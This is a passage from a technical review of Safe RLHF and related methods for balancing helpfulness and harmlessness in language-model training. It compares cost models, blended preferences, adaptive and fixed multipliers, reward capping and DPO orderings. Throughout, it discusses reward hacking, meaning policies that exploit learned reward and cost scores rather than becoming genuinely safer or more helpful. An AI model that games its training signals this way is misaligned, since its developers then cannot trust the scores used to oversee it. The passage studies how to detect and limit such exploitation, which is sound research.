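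The cost model's third-round accuracy is less impressive given the mix of answers. In that round, 83% of the collected pairs contained two safe answers and only 6% contained two harmful ones. If the test pairs had the same mix, a rule that called every answer safe would have been right about 89% of the time, slightly more often than the cost model. The cost model is still more useful than such a rule, which would catch no harm at all, but its accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the remaining harm it caught.

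### Training on a single preference

To test what separation contributes, Dai and colleagues took the answers from the first round, asked crowdworkers for one overall preference per pair, and trained a policy on those preferences with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 then compared the policy with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness improved notably. Harmlessness also improved, but they describe the gain as significantly smaller than under Safe RLHF.

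The comparison covers one round and one base model, so Beaver-v1 is the right model to compare with the blended one. The model with the 2.45% harm rate had two more rounds of fresh answers, labels and scorers. Retraining a scorer on the latest policy's answers corrects some of the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. A blended preference model could also benefit from retraining, but Dai and colleagues didn't try it.

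Even within the first round, Safe RLHF and the blended model differed in labels, number of models and weighting. For each pair of answers, Safe RLHF had a helpfulness ranking, a harmlessness ranking and a safety label for each answer, while the blended model had only one preference. Safe RLHF also used two scorers of 7 billion parameters each, while the blended design presumably used one. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models suffered less from over-optimization, so the extra capacity might help on its own. A separate test of seven fixed weights on cost isolates the effect of weighting, but no run isolates the effect of the labels or the number of models.

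The extra safety labels could matter a great deal. In the first round, about 44% of pairs contained two harmful answers, 41% contained two safe ones and 15% contained one of each. When both answers are harmful, an annotator giving an overall preference may well pick the more useful one. A blended model trained on that choice doesn't learn that both answers are unacceptable, but the cost model does because each answer has its own safety label. A fairer test would give the blended model the same safety labels through an extra term in its loss, or use a fixed rule to build its overall preference from the separate labels.

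The harmlessness win rate also doesn't measure harm alone, because GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness reward helpfulness too. They call for a higher score when a response is harmless and follows the user's instructions, and they add that once a response is safe, "it has to try to bring more helpful information". A policy can therefore gain on this measure by being more useful, without being any safer. This doesn't necessarily favour Safe RLHF, since the same judge scored both policies.

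### What the agreement figures can support

The case for separate labels is largely that people gave them more consistently. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% of overall preferences. Researchers who inspected the labels also approved more of the separate ones.

The inspection figures are not fully comparable, because 90% was the minimum for accepting separate labels. Dai and colleagues accepted a batch only if researchers agreed with at least 90% of the sample, and could return batches that fell short. The overall preferences had an approval rate below 80%, which would have failed that test, but the researchers still trained a policy with them. Part of the blended model's disadvantage could come from the lower standard for its labels, since it may have learned from some that the project would otherwise have rejected.

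Agreement on each separate question also doesn't say how noisy the labels are once training combines them. A small original calculation shows the problem. For each pair, take one answer's true lead over the other in helpfulness, and its true lead in harm. Suppose that each lead is normally distributed with variance 1, and that every annotator sees it with independent normal noise of variance $v$. Two annotators then pick the same answer with probability

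$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{1+v}\right)$$

The published agreement rates imply noise variances of 0.779 for helpfulness, 1.015 for safety and 1.794 for overall preferences, all relative to a true lead with variance 1.

Subtracting the harm judgement from the helpfulness judgement, with equal weight on each, gives a combined judgement with a noise variance of 1.794. The true combined lead has variance $2 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between being more helpful and being more harmful. If the two are unrelated, the combined judgement is clearly better than a single overall preference, and two annotators would agree about 68% of the time. If $\rho = 0.5$, the true lead has variance 1 and agreement drops to 61.65%, the same as when the crowdworkers judged the answers overall. If $\rho$ is higher than that, the combined judgement is noisier than the single one.

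Annotators could have understood the question and still agreed less on overall preferences. When the more helpful answer is usually also the more harmful one, its advantage in helpfulness and its disadvantage in harm partly cancel, leaving a smaller difference to detect. The same cancellation affects a policy trained on reward minus cost. Dai and colleagues don't report $\rho$, but it is probably positive on prompts that ask for something dangerous, where a complete answer is both more helpful and more harmful. The calculation assumes equal weights and independent noise, and it applies only to labels. A trained scorer averages over many labels, which may remove much of the noise.

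We could get around these difficulties if we knew how accurately the blended preference model predicts held-out overall preferences, and how well it ranks the same pairs for helpfulness and for harm. Dai and colleagues report no accuracy for that model, so we can't tell whether the policy learned less about safety because its scorer was inaccurate, because the annotators cared more about helpfulness, or because training exploited the score.

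### A separate cost model can also do badly

In another ablation, Dai and colleagues kept a separate signal for harm but replaced the cost model, which was trained on rankings and safety labels, with the raw output of a classifier trained to tell safe answers from harmful ones. GPT-4 again compared the resulting policy with Alpaca-7B, and harmlessness improved significantly less than under full Safe RLHF.

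A plausible reason is that a classifier is trained to put answers on the correct side of a line, but not to rank the answers on each side. It may give nearly the same score to a mildly harmful answer and a very harmful one. A policy would then improve its score very little by moving from the second to the first, and could improve it through changes that merely make the classifier more confident. The experiment doesn't show whether this policy made such changes, because it doesn't compare the classifier's scores with a judge's ratings throughout training.

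Dai and colleagues also tested the opposite simplification, training a cost model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly and matched only 55.4% of safety labels, compared with 74.47% and 95.62% for the full cost model. Rankings don't determine where zero, the threshold between safe and harmful, lies, so a low score on the labels is unsurprising. Moving the threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the costs of safe and harmful answers overlapped so much that the researchers found no workable dividing line. Rankings only compare answers to the same prompt, so the safer of two terrible answers can get a lower cost than a harmless answer to a different prompt.

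The safety labels improved the rankings by about five points and also set the threshold. The missing control in the single-preference experiment therefore matters more, because much of what made the cost model good came from an extra kind of label that a blended model could also use. The classifier result shows that a separate harm score is not enough to reproduce Safe RLHF's gains.

### Why the study can't show which design resists exploitation

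Dai and colleagues write that continued training with the same reward and cost models can easily lead to reward hacking. To avoid it, they compared versions of each policy saved at different training steps and looked for one that was "sufficiently trained but not over-optimized". They did this for Safe RLHF, single-preference PPO, the fixed-weight baselines and the other ablations.

Dai and colleagues chose checkpoints using the unified reward and cost models, together with human ratings of a small test set. Only policies that looked good enough went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and people. This is sensible for a developer who wants a usable model, but it leaves out the part of training that would show whether one design is harder to exploit. If one policy had begun to exploit the blended score after 100 steps and another had begun to exploit the separate scores after 300, or the reverse,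 the final comparison would not show it. The paper doesn't report which step was chosen for each method or how far each policy had moved from Alpaca-7B.

The selection procedure might not have been neutral either. The unified models share labels with Safe RLHF's own scorers, so they are well suited to selecting the best Safe RLHF policy. For single-preference PPO, the version they score highest could differ from the one people would choose on overall quality. The human ratings reduce this risk, but the sample was small.

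For either design, the study doesn't plot a learned score against an independent judge's ratings during training. Dai and colleagues released their code and preference data, along with evaluation data for the PPO, classifier and fixed-weight runs. Someone could produce the missing plot by repeating the first round, saving the policy at regular intervals and having people rate each version.

### Later comparisons

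*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a replication. Its team at Peking University included several of the people behind Safe RLHF. They collected 166,800 pairs of answers and gave them both separate and overall labels. In an example from the conference version (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the answer preferred overall is a refusal to recommend poisons.

They then trained three Alpaca models with ordinary PPO on the overall preferences and with Safe RLHF on the separate ones. Both methods used the same learning rate, KL penalty and amount of data. Each figure below is the trained model's win rate against its own starting model.

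| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Safe RLHF did better in all six comparisons, and a result across three models is harder to attribute to chance. The pattern differs from the original study by Dai and colleagues, where the single preference model fell short on harmlessness. On Alpaca1, the model generation they used, the two methods were almost level on harmlessness, while Safe RLHF led by 5.9 points on helpfulness.

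The newer labels may explain the change. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels before annotators made their decisions, and they required researchers to agree with more than 85% of a final sample. Better quality control may have made overall preferences more reliable, which would have reduced the blended model's disadvantage, but this is a guess because they don't report agreement separately for the two kinds of label. The 2024 version also doesn't name the judge that determined the win rates. If it was GPT-4, the judge wasn't fully independent, because it had helped produce the training labels.

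The design has the same main weakness as the first experiment, because the labels, models and weighting all change together. The two trained policies also weren't compared directly with each other. The Safe RLHF policy had a win rate of 94.0% against Alpaca2, while the other policy had 88.6%. This suggests that the Safe RLHF policy is safer, but it doesn't show how often a judge would prefer it to the other policy.

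Ji and colleagues compared learned scores with human ratings, which comes closer to measuring exploitation. They had people grade the safety of answers from a range of models and found that the cost model gave higher scores to answers with worse grades. A score of zero fell roughly where the raters put the border between safe and unsafe. This is good evidence that the cost model works on ordinary answers, but it could still fail on answers from a policy trained against it, which are the ones that matter for exploitation.

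Work from 2025 adds little to the comparison with a blended model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images and reports better results than ordinary RLHF. But its PPO baselines train on helpfulness alone or safety alone, so none of them learns a blend of the two.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) includes no blended model either, but it varies the cost model and the training objective separately. With Safe RLHF's own cost model and Lagrangian method, human judges rated 64.0% of answers safe. The prompts were different from those behind the 2.45% harm rate, and evidently harder. Replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers to 75.3%, while replacing only the training objective raised it to 70.3%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6% with the new cost model and to 63.0% with the new objective. The safety results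 for the two cost models differed by 11 points under the same method, which is enough that a blended model might beat one design with separate models and lose to another.

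## Does an adaptive multiplier do better than a fixed weight?

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier throughout training, but a developer could use the same reward and cost models with a weight chosen in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, and none produced as good a policy as the multiplier did. However, the two methods may also have differed in how strongly they kept the policy close to its starting model, so adaptation may not explain all of the improvement. Other researchers have calculated a suitable weight before training, or reduced exploitation of a single score by capping it, which needs no second model.

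### Seven fixed weights

The baseline trains the policy on $R - \nu C$, with $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting policy with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 were too high, so the policy improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues judged that these policies still improved less than Safe RLHF's. They show the win rates only as points on a chart, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

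Dai and colleagues use "over-optimizing" to describe extreme results in which a policy pursued one goal at the expense of the other, which is different from exploitation. A policy trained with a weight of 100 could be as harmless as its learned cost suggests and still be useless. They don't report learned scores for the fixed-weight policies, so readers can't tell from the results whether those policies exploited the learned models.

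Both methods use the same labels and scorers, so the experiment can't show whether two models beat one. Comparing a fixed-weight policy with the policy trained on a single overall preference would be more useful for that question, since neither has an adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues plot the single-preference policy on the same chart as a curve fitted to the fixed-weight results, but they don't discuss how the two compare.

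The result is also puzzling in theory, because the right constant should give the same policy as the multiplier. The seven weights tested may have missed that constant, since none fell between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. But a poorly chosen constant should make the policy worse on only one of its two goals. If a policy exactly maximizes $R - \nu C$ minus the KL penalty, no other policy at the same KL distance can have both a higher learned reward and a lower learned cost. For Safe RLHF to win on both, it must have moved further from the starting model, or the fixed-weight runs must have stopped short of their best policies, or GPT-4's ratings must have diverged from the learned scores. The last explanation would be the most interesting, because it would mean that the fixed-weight policies exploited their scores more, but the published results can't distinguish it from the others.

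Dai and colleagues' explanation is that the multiplier falls once the policy meets the safety limit, so training stops pushing for more harmlessness than the limit requires. This could matter in a short run. The published curve for the first round covers about 300 steps, and its axes extend to 6 for the multiplier and from 2 down to −6 for average cost. If the data span those axes, learned cost fell far below the limit of 0. At the constrained optimum, it would equal the limit unless the multiplier were zero. So the policy was probably still changing, and a high weight followed by a low one could have produced a policy that no fixed weight would.

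Two controls that are easy to run would help test this. One would fix the weight at the average value of Safe RLHF's multiplier. The other would replay Safe RLHF's recorded sequence of multipliers in a new run, regardless of the new policy's costs. If the replay did as well as Safe RLHF, the benefit would come from the schedule and not from responding to the cost model.

### The effect of dividing by $1+\lambda$

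As explained earlier, Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty between reward and cost and divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$. Multiplying that objective by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C] - \frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

An ordinary weighted sum would maximize $\mathbb{E}[R] - \nu\,\mathbb{E}[C] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. With the same weight on cost ($\nu = \lambda$) and the same $\beta$, Safe RLHF's KL penalty is $(1+\lambda)/2$ times as strong. At $\lambda = 10$ the factor is 5.5, which is equivalent to keeping the ordinary KL penalty and dividing the reward and cost terms by 5.5.

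Safe RLHF also trains on Alpaca's instruction data to help the policy keep its original abilities, and it doesn't divide that loss by $1+\lambda$. Relative to the scores, this second restraint is therefore $1+\lambda$ times as strong as it would be with an ordinary sum of the scores. The table gives both factors for the seven weights.

| Weight on cost | KL penalty, relative to an ordinary sum | Instruction-data loss, relative to an ordinary sum |
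|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 101 |

A second published version of the equations applies the full KL penalty to both reward and cost, instead of half to each. Using that version would double every figure in the middle column.

Dai and colleagues define the baseline's score as $R - \nu C$ and don't say whether they divided it by $1+\nu$. Other researchers can check, because the released code includes the baseline. If they divided it and treated the KL penalty in the same way, this confound disappears. If they didn't, the runs with high weights had a much weaker effective KL penalty than Safe RLHF. In the earlier Gaussian example, the exact solution's KL distance is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so an ordinary sum with a weight of 10 would give a KL distance about 30 times that of Safe RLHF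 at the same multiplier.

The division also limits how strongly cost can influence training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point reduction in an answer's cost adds 10 to the exponent in the optimal-policy formula when $\lambda = 1$, 18.2 when $\lambda = 10$, and never more than 20. In an ordinary sum, weights of 1, 10 and 100 would add 10, 100 and 1,000. Some of the damage at the highest fixed weights could therefore come from a KL penalty too weak to restrain such large scores, rather than from the weight being constant.

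Evidence on how much the KL penalty matters is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it helped little, but when Fu and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in their PPO runs, the learned reward fell and the judged win rate improved. If Dai and colleagues' setup behaved like Fu and colleagues', the high-weight runs would have been more prone to exploitation than they would be in a fair comparison.

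The confound is smallest at weights of 1 and 2, where the comparison is closest. The KL penalties are equal at 1 and differ by a factor of only 1.5 at 2. The instruction-data loss still differs by factors of two and three, respectively, and it may have been a strong restraint, since Dai and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 8 in the first round. The division could explain much of the failure at weights of 10 and 100, but it explains the shortfall at 1 and 2 less convincingly.

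An adaptive multiplier does not require the division. FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, offers the division as an optional setting and credits it to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). Researchers could apply it to both methods or to neither.

### Fixed and adaptive weights in control tasks

Engineers have compared the two approaches for longer in robotics and industrial control, where the cost is usually measured rather than learned. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a PPO controller that had to follow demand while keeping temperatures within limits. An adaptive multiplier led to fewer and smaller violations than any fixed multiplier tested, and fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 allowed large violations. The adaptive version still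 broke the limits early in training, before its multipliers had grown.

A good fixed multiplier can be hard to guess. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, on five simulated navigation and movement tasks. For each task, the researchers looked for the largest multiplier that kept the agent's return above 75% of what it earned with no penalty. That multiplier was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two, so a value that suited one task could be 30 times too large for another. The adaptive multiplier peaked, on average, at 25% to 46% of these values and then slowly declined.

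In the same study, the researchers chose their fixed-weight baseline more carefully than Dai and colleagues did. They used the multiplier with the fewest violations among those that didn't clearly reduce the return. Researchers studying language models could do the same by searching for the best fixed weight on one set of prompts and comparing it with the adaptive method on another.

Stooke and colleagues found that adaptive multipliers tend to oscillate and overshoot, causing the agent to repeatedly break the cost limit during training. The usual update adds up past violations, so the multiplier can stay high after the cost has fallen or low after it has risen. The researchers damped these swings by adding terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) notes that both the usual update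 and this modified one need retuning for each environment, and that a large multiplier can destabilize training by forcing aggressive steps.

These studies support using adaptation to find a reasonable weight without a long search. They provide little evidence about exploitation, because a cost model may become less accurate when a system trains against it, unlike a temperature sensor. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* provides some evidence against adaptation in language models, since its new training objective, which raised the share of safe answers, uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier.

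### Calculating the weight before training

Huang and colleagues avoid both the search and the adjustment. Their method requires the trained policy's average safety score to beat the starting model's by a chosen margin $b$, or in terms of cost, average cost to fall by at least $b$. If $\bar{C}$ is the starting model's average cost, the best weight is the value of $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimizes

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda(\bar{C} - b)$$

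Everything in this formula comes from the starting model's answers. The function's slope at any $\lambda$ is the fall in cost that the optimal policy for that weight would achieve, minus $b$. A negative slope means the weight is too low to reach the target, and a positive slope means it is higher than necessary. The function is convex, so a simple downhill search finds the lowest point. The policy then needs only one training run, with the weight held constant.

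With normally distributed scores, the answer has a simple form. Suppose learned cost has variance $\sigma_C^2$ and its covariance with learned reward is $\kappa$, the same for every prompt. By the reweighting rule used earlier, average cost falls by $(\lambda\sigma_C^2 - \kappa)/\beta$, so the required weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\beta b + \kappa}{\sigma_C^2}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a safety target of three points and a cost variance of 1.5, the weight is 0.2 if reward and cost are unrelated. If more helpful answers tend to be more harmful, with a covariance of 0.5, the weight rises to 0.53. Doubling $\beta$ in the unrelated case doubles the weight to 0.4. The right constant depends on the safety target, the KL penalty and the units of both scores, so a constant that fails in one experiment isn't evidence against constants in general.

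Huang and colleagues object to adjusting the multiplier during training partly because of the compute it takes. Each new multiplier changes the objective, and finding the best policy for it would take a full training run. Safe RLHF takes a small training step instead, so it adjusts the multiplier using the costs of a policy that isn't fully trained for the previous adjustment. They warn that this can converge poorly, and that alternating updates can fail to settle even though the underlying problem is convex. Their own method computes the scores in advance, so a developer can try many safety targets and KL strengths on the same set of answers.

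Defining the target as an improvement also removes one kind of cost error. Suppose the cost model scores every answer to questions about medicines two points too high. In Safe RLHF, this raises the average cost, which raises the multiplier. In Huang and colleagues' method, the starting model's answers are also scored two points too high, so the error cancels out. Only errors shared by all answers to a prompt cancel this way. If the cost model underrates harm in answers that open with an apology, the calculated weight and the trained policy will both reflect the mistake. Meeting the required improvement also doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe, since the starting model may be very harmful.

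The calculation is also limited when the policy moves far from the original. Huang and colleagues illustrated it with 128 answers per prompt. Reweighting 128 equally likely answers can't produce a KL distance from the original above $\log 128$, or about 4.9. A policy trained further than that will give answers that the sample represents poorly or not at all, and a scorer is most likely to be wrong on those answers. An adaptive multiplier uses costs measured on the current policy's answers, although those costs still come from a learned model.

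Latham and Moharrami did a similar calculation with the two goals reversed. They maximized a learned safety score while requiring learned helpfulness to close at least 70% of the gap between a reference policy and always picking the answer scored as more helpful. They trained no language model, and their policy only chose between the two recorded answers to each prompt in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. On about 7,000 test examples, learned helpfulness was −0.629, which met the requirement of at least −0.647. Average safety was −1.604, compared with −1.900 for the reference policy on the training examples. They caution that learned scores don't measure true welfare. The policy also couldn't have discovered new ways to exploit those scores, because it had only two fixed answers per prompt.

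### When one score dominates

A weight can also fail to have its intended effect because the two scores vary by different amounts. The problem is easy to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. As Fu and colleagues set it out for a single reward, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

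$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Developers can combine the reward and cost scores and then standardize the result, or standardize each score before combining them. The example below is an original calculation with a weight of 1 on cost. Answer A is the most helpful of four answers but is harmful, while the other three are safe.

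| Answer | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.39 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −1.51 | −0.76 |

If the scores are combined first, training encourages the harmful answer A exactly as much as the safe answer B. The rewards span six points and the costs only two, so helpfulness has more influence despite the equal weights. A reward model that overrates A's helpfulness would make this worse.

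Standardizing first removes the imbalance and turns A's advantage negative, but it can also magnify noise in the costs. Suppose all four answers are safe, with a cost of −5.00 for A and −5.01 for the others. The standardized costs and the last column of the table would be the same as before. Training would then discourage the most helpful answer because of a difference of 0.01, which is almost certainly noise. On harmless prompts, this could make the policy less helpful and teach it to exploit trivial features of the cost model.

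An adaptive multiplier corrects only part of the problem. If helpfulness dominates and average cost rises above the limit, the multiplier will rise too. In the first case, a weight of 2 would reduce A's advantage to zero, so training would encourage only B. But the same multiplier applies to every prompt, and the spread of each score varies by prompt, so a weight that works for requests about weapons may be too high for recipes.

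In GRPO, dividing the combined score by $1+\lambda$ does not change the advantages, because it shrinks each score's distance from the group mean and the group's standard deviation by the same factor. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, changing the weight does not affect how strongly the scores count overall relative to the penalty. Comparing fixed and adaptive weights under GRPO would therefore avoid much of the uncertainty about the Safe RLHF baseline.

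### Capping one score instead of adding another

Dai and colleagues use "reward shaping" to mean a weighted sum of two scores, whereas Fu and colleagues use it to mean transforming a single score before training on it. Fu and colleagues prefer the sigmoid described earlier, which turns the reward into the reward model's estimated chance that an answer beats one from the starting model.

This work measured exploitation, which the fixed-weight experiment did not. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated chance of winning agreed with the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A cap helps by removing most of the incentive to push scores into that higher range.

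They compared the sigmoid with several other defences by final length-adjusted win rate against the starting model. The sigmoid reached 70.8%, compared with 67.0% for rescaling rewards to their running minimum and maximum and 60.7% for averaging the weights of five reward models. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of both alternatives declined while the sigmoid's held steady. The sigmoid also needed no new labels and worked about as well with one reference answer per prompt as with ten.

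Two of the failures are directly relevant to separate scorers. One method gave the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and trained the policy on quality alone. Its final win rate was 0%, so separating out a known source of error evidently did not prevent exploitation there. The other method, which Fu and colleagues took from Safe RLHF, penalized large reward model outputs during the reward model's training. It also ended at 0%. Dai and colleagues applied this penalty to both of their scorers in the second and third rounds, with a coefficient of 0.01 compared with Fu and colleagues' 0.005. The result may not carry over to Safe RLHF, but it is a reason not to expect much protection from the penalty.

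The sigmoid's benefit varied across models and algorithms. With PPO and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model, the unmodified reward led to a win rate of zero, while training with the sigmoid remained stable. With GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the unmodified reward fell from about 68% to 52% as the learned reward kept rising. The sigmoid reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and the win rate ended near 62%. DPO reached about 74%. Qwen3-4B showed no sustained exploitation, and with GRPO the unmodified reward finished slightly ahead of the sigmoid, at 84% to 81%.

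GPT-5-nano judged these later runs. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons and agreed with it about 75% of the time, close to the 78% of the time they agreed with each other. This agreement reasonably supports large differences, such as a collapse to zero, but not a three-point lead.

Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint in a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. A team that already selects checkpoints with human ratings, as Dai and colleagues did, would probably gain less from it.

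Capping a score takes less work than collecting a second set of labels and training a cost model, and the evidence that it reduces exploitation is more direct than the evidence from the fixed-weight comparison. But the capping experiments used general preference data or data about helpfulness, with no cost model and no separate measure of harm. Capping a blended score also doesn't show whether a high score came from usefulness or safety. A useful next experiment would compare a capped blended score with Safe RLHF, with a judge rating both policies throughout training.

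Developers could also combine the methods, though they would have to choose the weight again. A sigmoid reward cannot exceed 1, so with a weight of 1, a one-point rise in cost would outweigh any gain in helpfulness. A fixed weight tuned for the uncapped reward would produce a very cautious policy. An adaptive multiplier would at least start to fall once average cost was below the limit.

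## How does DPO on a single preference ordering compare?

A developer can collect separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, merge them into one ordering with a fixed rule, and train on the result. DPO policies trained on such orderings have matched or beaten Safe RLHF when judged on safety. PPO with one reward model, trained on the same kind of ordering, scored better on both helpfulness and harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model Dai and colleagues released. Separate labels may therefore be useful without separate models. One of these comparisons provides the most direct evidence so far that Safe RLHF policies exploit the reward and cost models they are trained against, although DPO can over-optimize too.

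### Turning two sets of labels into one ordering

Xu and colleagues rank the more helpful answer first if both are safe, and otherwise the safer one. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", the refusal always wins, even if half the annotators would have picked the other answer overall.

A single score can represent this ordering, which puts every safe answer above every harmful one, then ranks the safe answers by helpfulness and the harmful ones by harmlessness. But the ordering ignores how large the differences are. A safe answer ranks above a slightly harmful one no matter how much more useful the harmful one is, and a very safe answer has no advantage over one that is barely safe.

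This comparison tests a different claim from the single-preference experiment by Dai and colleagues, because it keeps the separate annotations and removes only the separate models. If the combined ordering works as well as Safe RLHF, that is evidence against needing two models, but not against asking annotators two questions.

Pairs with two harmful answers are the awkward case, and they were common in the first round of Safe RLHF data. Xu and colleagues' rule ranks the less harmful answer higher, while some later methods drop the pair. Merging labels is common. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses nearly the same rule for its DPO-safe-first baseline, and *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) combines helpfulness preferences and safety labels into a global ranking.

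### The same ordering under DPO and PPO

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the combined ordering. They scored its answers with the Safe RLHF project's released reward and cost models, which they hadn't used in training. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, the released Safe RLHF model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from an Alpaca-tuned model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
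| DPO, after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two harmful answers | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO, starting from the Alpaca-tuned model | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

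DPO's results depended heavily on which pairs were in the training data. Dropping the pairs with two harmful answers improved both safety and helpfulness, probably because a preference between two harmful answers still teaches the policy to favour a harmful one. Dropping the pairs with two safe answers made the policy safer but much less helpful. The rule uses the helpfulness ranking only for those pairs, so without them the policy learned nothing from the helpfulness labels.

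Xu and colleagues also used this DPO policy in their final comparison, where the same three figures appear. Their finding that PPO is more helpful than DPO is therefore based partly on a DPO policy that had no helpfulness rankings to learn from. The DPO policy whose training data kept the safe pairs was more helpful than the first PPO policy, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO was still more helpful and safer when it started from the same fine-tuned model.

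Xu and colleagues also trained PPO on the combined ordering. This result is more informative about separate models because the policy learned from one score built from separate labels, which is the control missing from the original Safe RLHF study. With Llama 1 7B, the same base as Beaver, this policy was 0.66 points more helpful than Beaver. Its average cost was −10.22, compared with −6.59 for Beaver, and 98.6% of its answers were safe, compared with 89.6% of Beaver's.

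This is good evidence that a single scorer can do well if its labels are clear. It isn't a controlled test, because the two teams trained their policies with different settings. Xu and colleagues improved PPO by using larger batches, normalizing advantages, and slowly updating the reference model in the KL penalty. Updating the reference model also lets the policy drift further from its starting point. In a separate dialogue test, these changes raised a learned reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so they may not explain the whole lead over Beaver.

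The learned scorers also provide the only evaluation of these policies. An average cost of −12 could reflect very safe answers or features that cost models score as safer than they are. The same uncertainty applies to iterative DPO, because each round generates new answers and labels them with a learned reward model. Between the first and fourth rounds, the average cost fell from −5.23 to −11.07 while helpfulness barely changed, and no person or outside model rated the answers.

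### SafeDPO and BSO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, reach almost the same ordering by returning to the requirement that every answer be safe, which Dai and colleagues had relaxed to a limit on the average. They give safe answers their ordinary reward and harmful answers a reward of minus infinity, so the optimal policy never produces a harmful answer. The rule for the data follows:

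- If the more helpful answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the more helpful answer is harmful and the other is safe, flip the pair.
- If both answers are harmful, drop the pair.

The method needs helpfulness rankings and safety labels, but no harmlessness rankings, cost model or multiplier.

A finite penalty would have nearly the same effect. Suppose that the starting model gives safe answers a total probability of at least $\delta$ on every prompt. Kim and colleagues show that a penalty $K$ on harmful answers keeps their total probability below $\varepsilon$ if

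$$K \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With rewards spanning 10 points, $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a penalty of 11.15 is enough. The ordering therefore acts like a fixed penalty on a yes-or-no safety label, slightly larger than the whole range of rewards. Because the label has only two values, the policy gains nothing from making a safe answer look even safer. Under Safe RLHF, the policy does gain from this whenever the multiplier on the cost model's score is above zero.

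SafeDPO also adds a margin $\Delta$ for pairs with one safe and one harmful answer. Writing DPO's implied reward as $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the loss on such a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - \hat r(x,y_{\text{harmful}}) - \Delta\big)$$

In theory the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since that policy already gives harmful answers zero probability. In practice it increases the gradient weight on each pair during training. With no margin, the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns the preference. With the published settings, $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at almost 1 and falls to 0.5 only when the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 damaged helpfulness.

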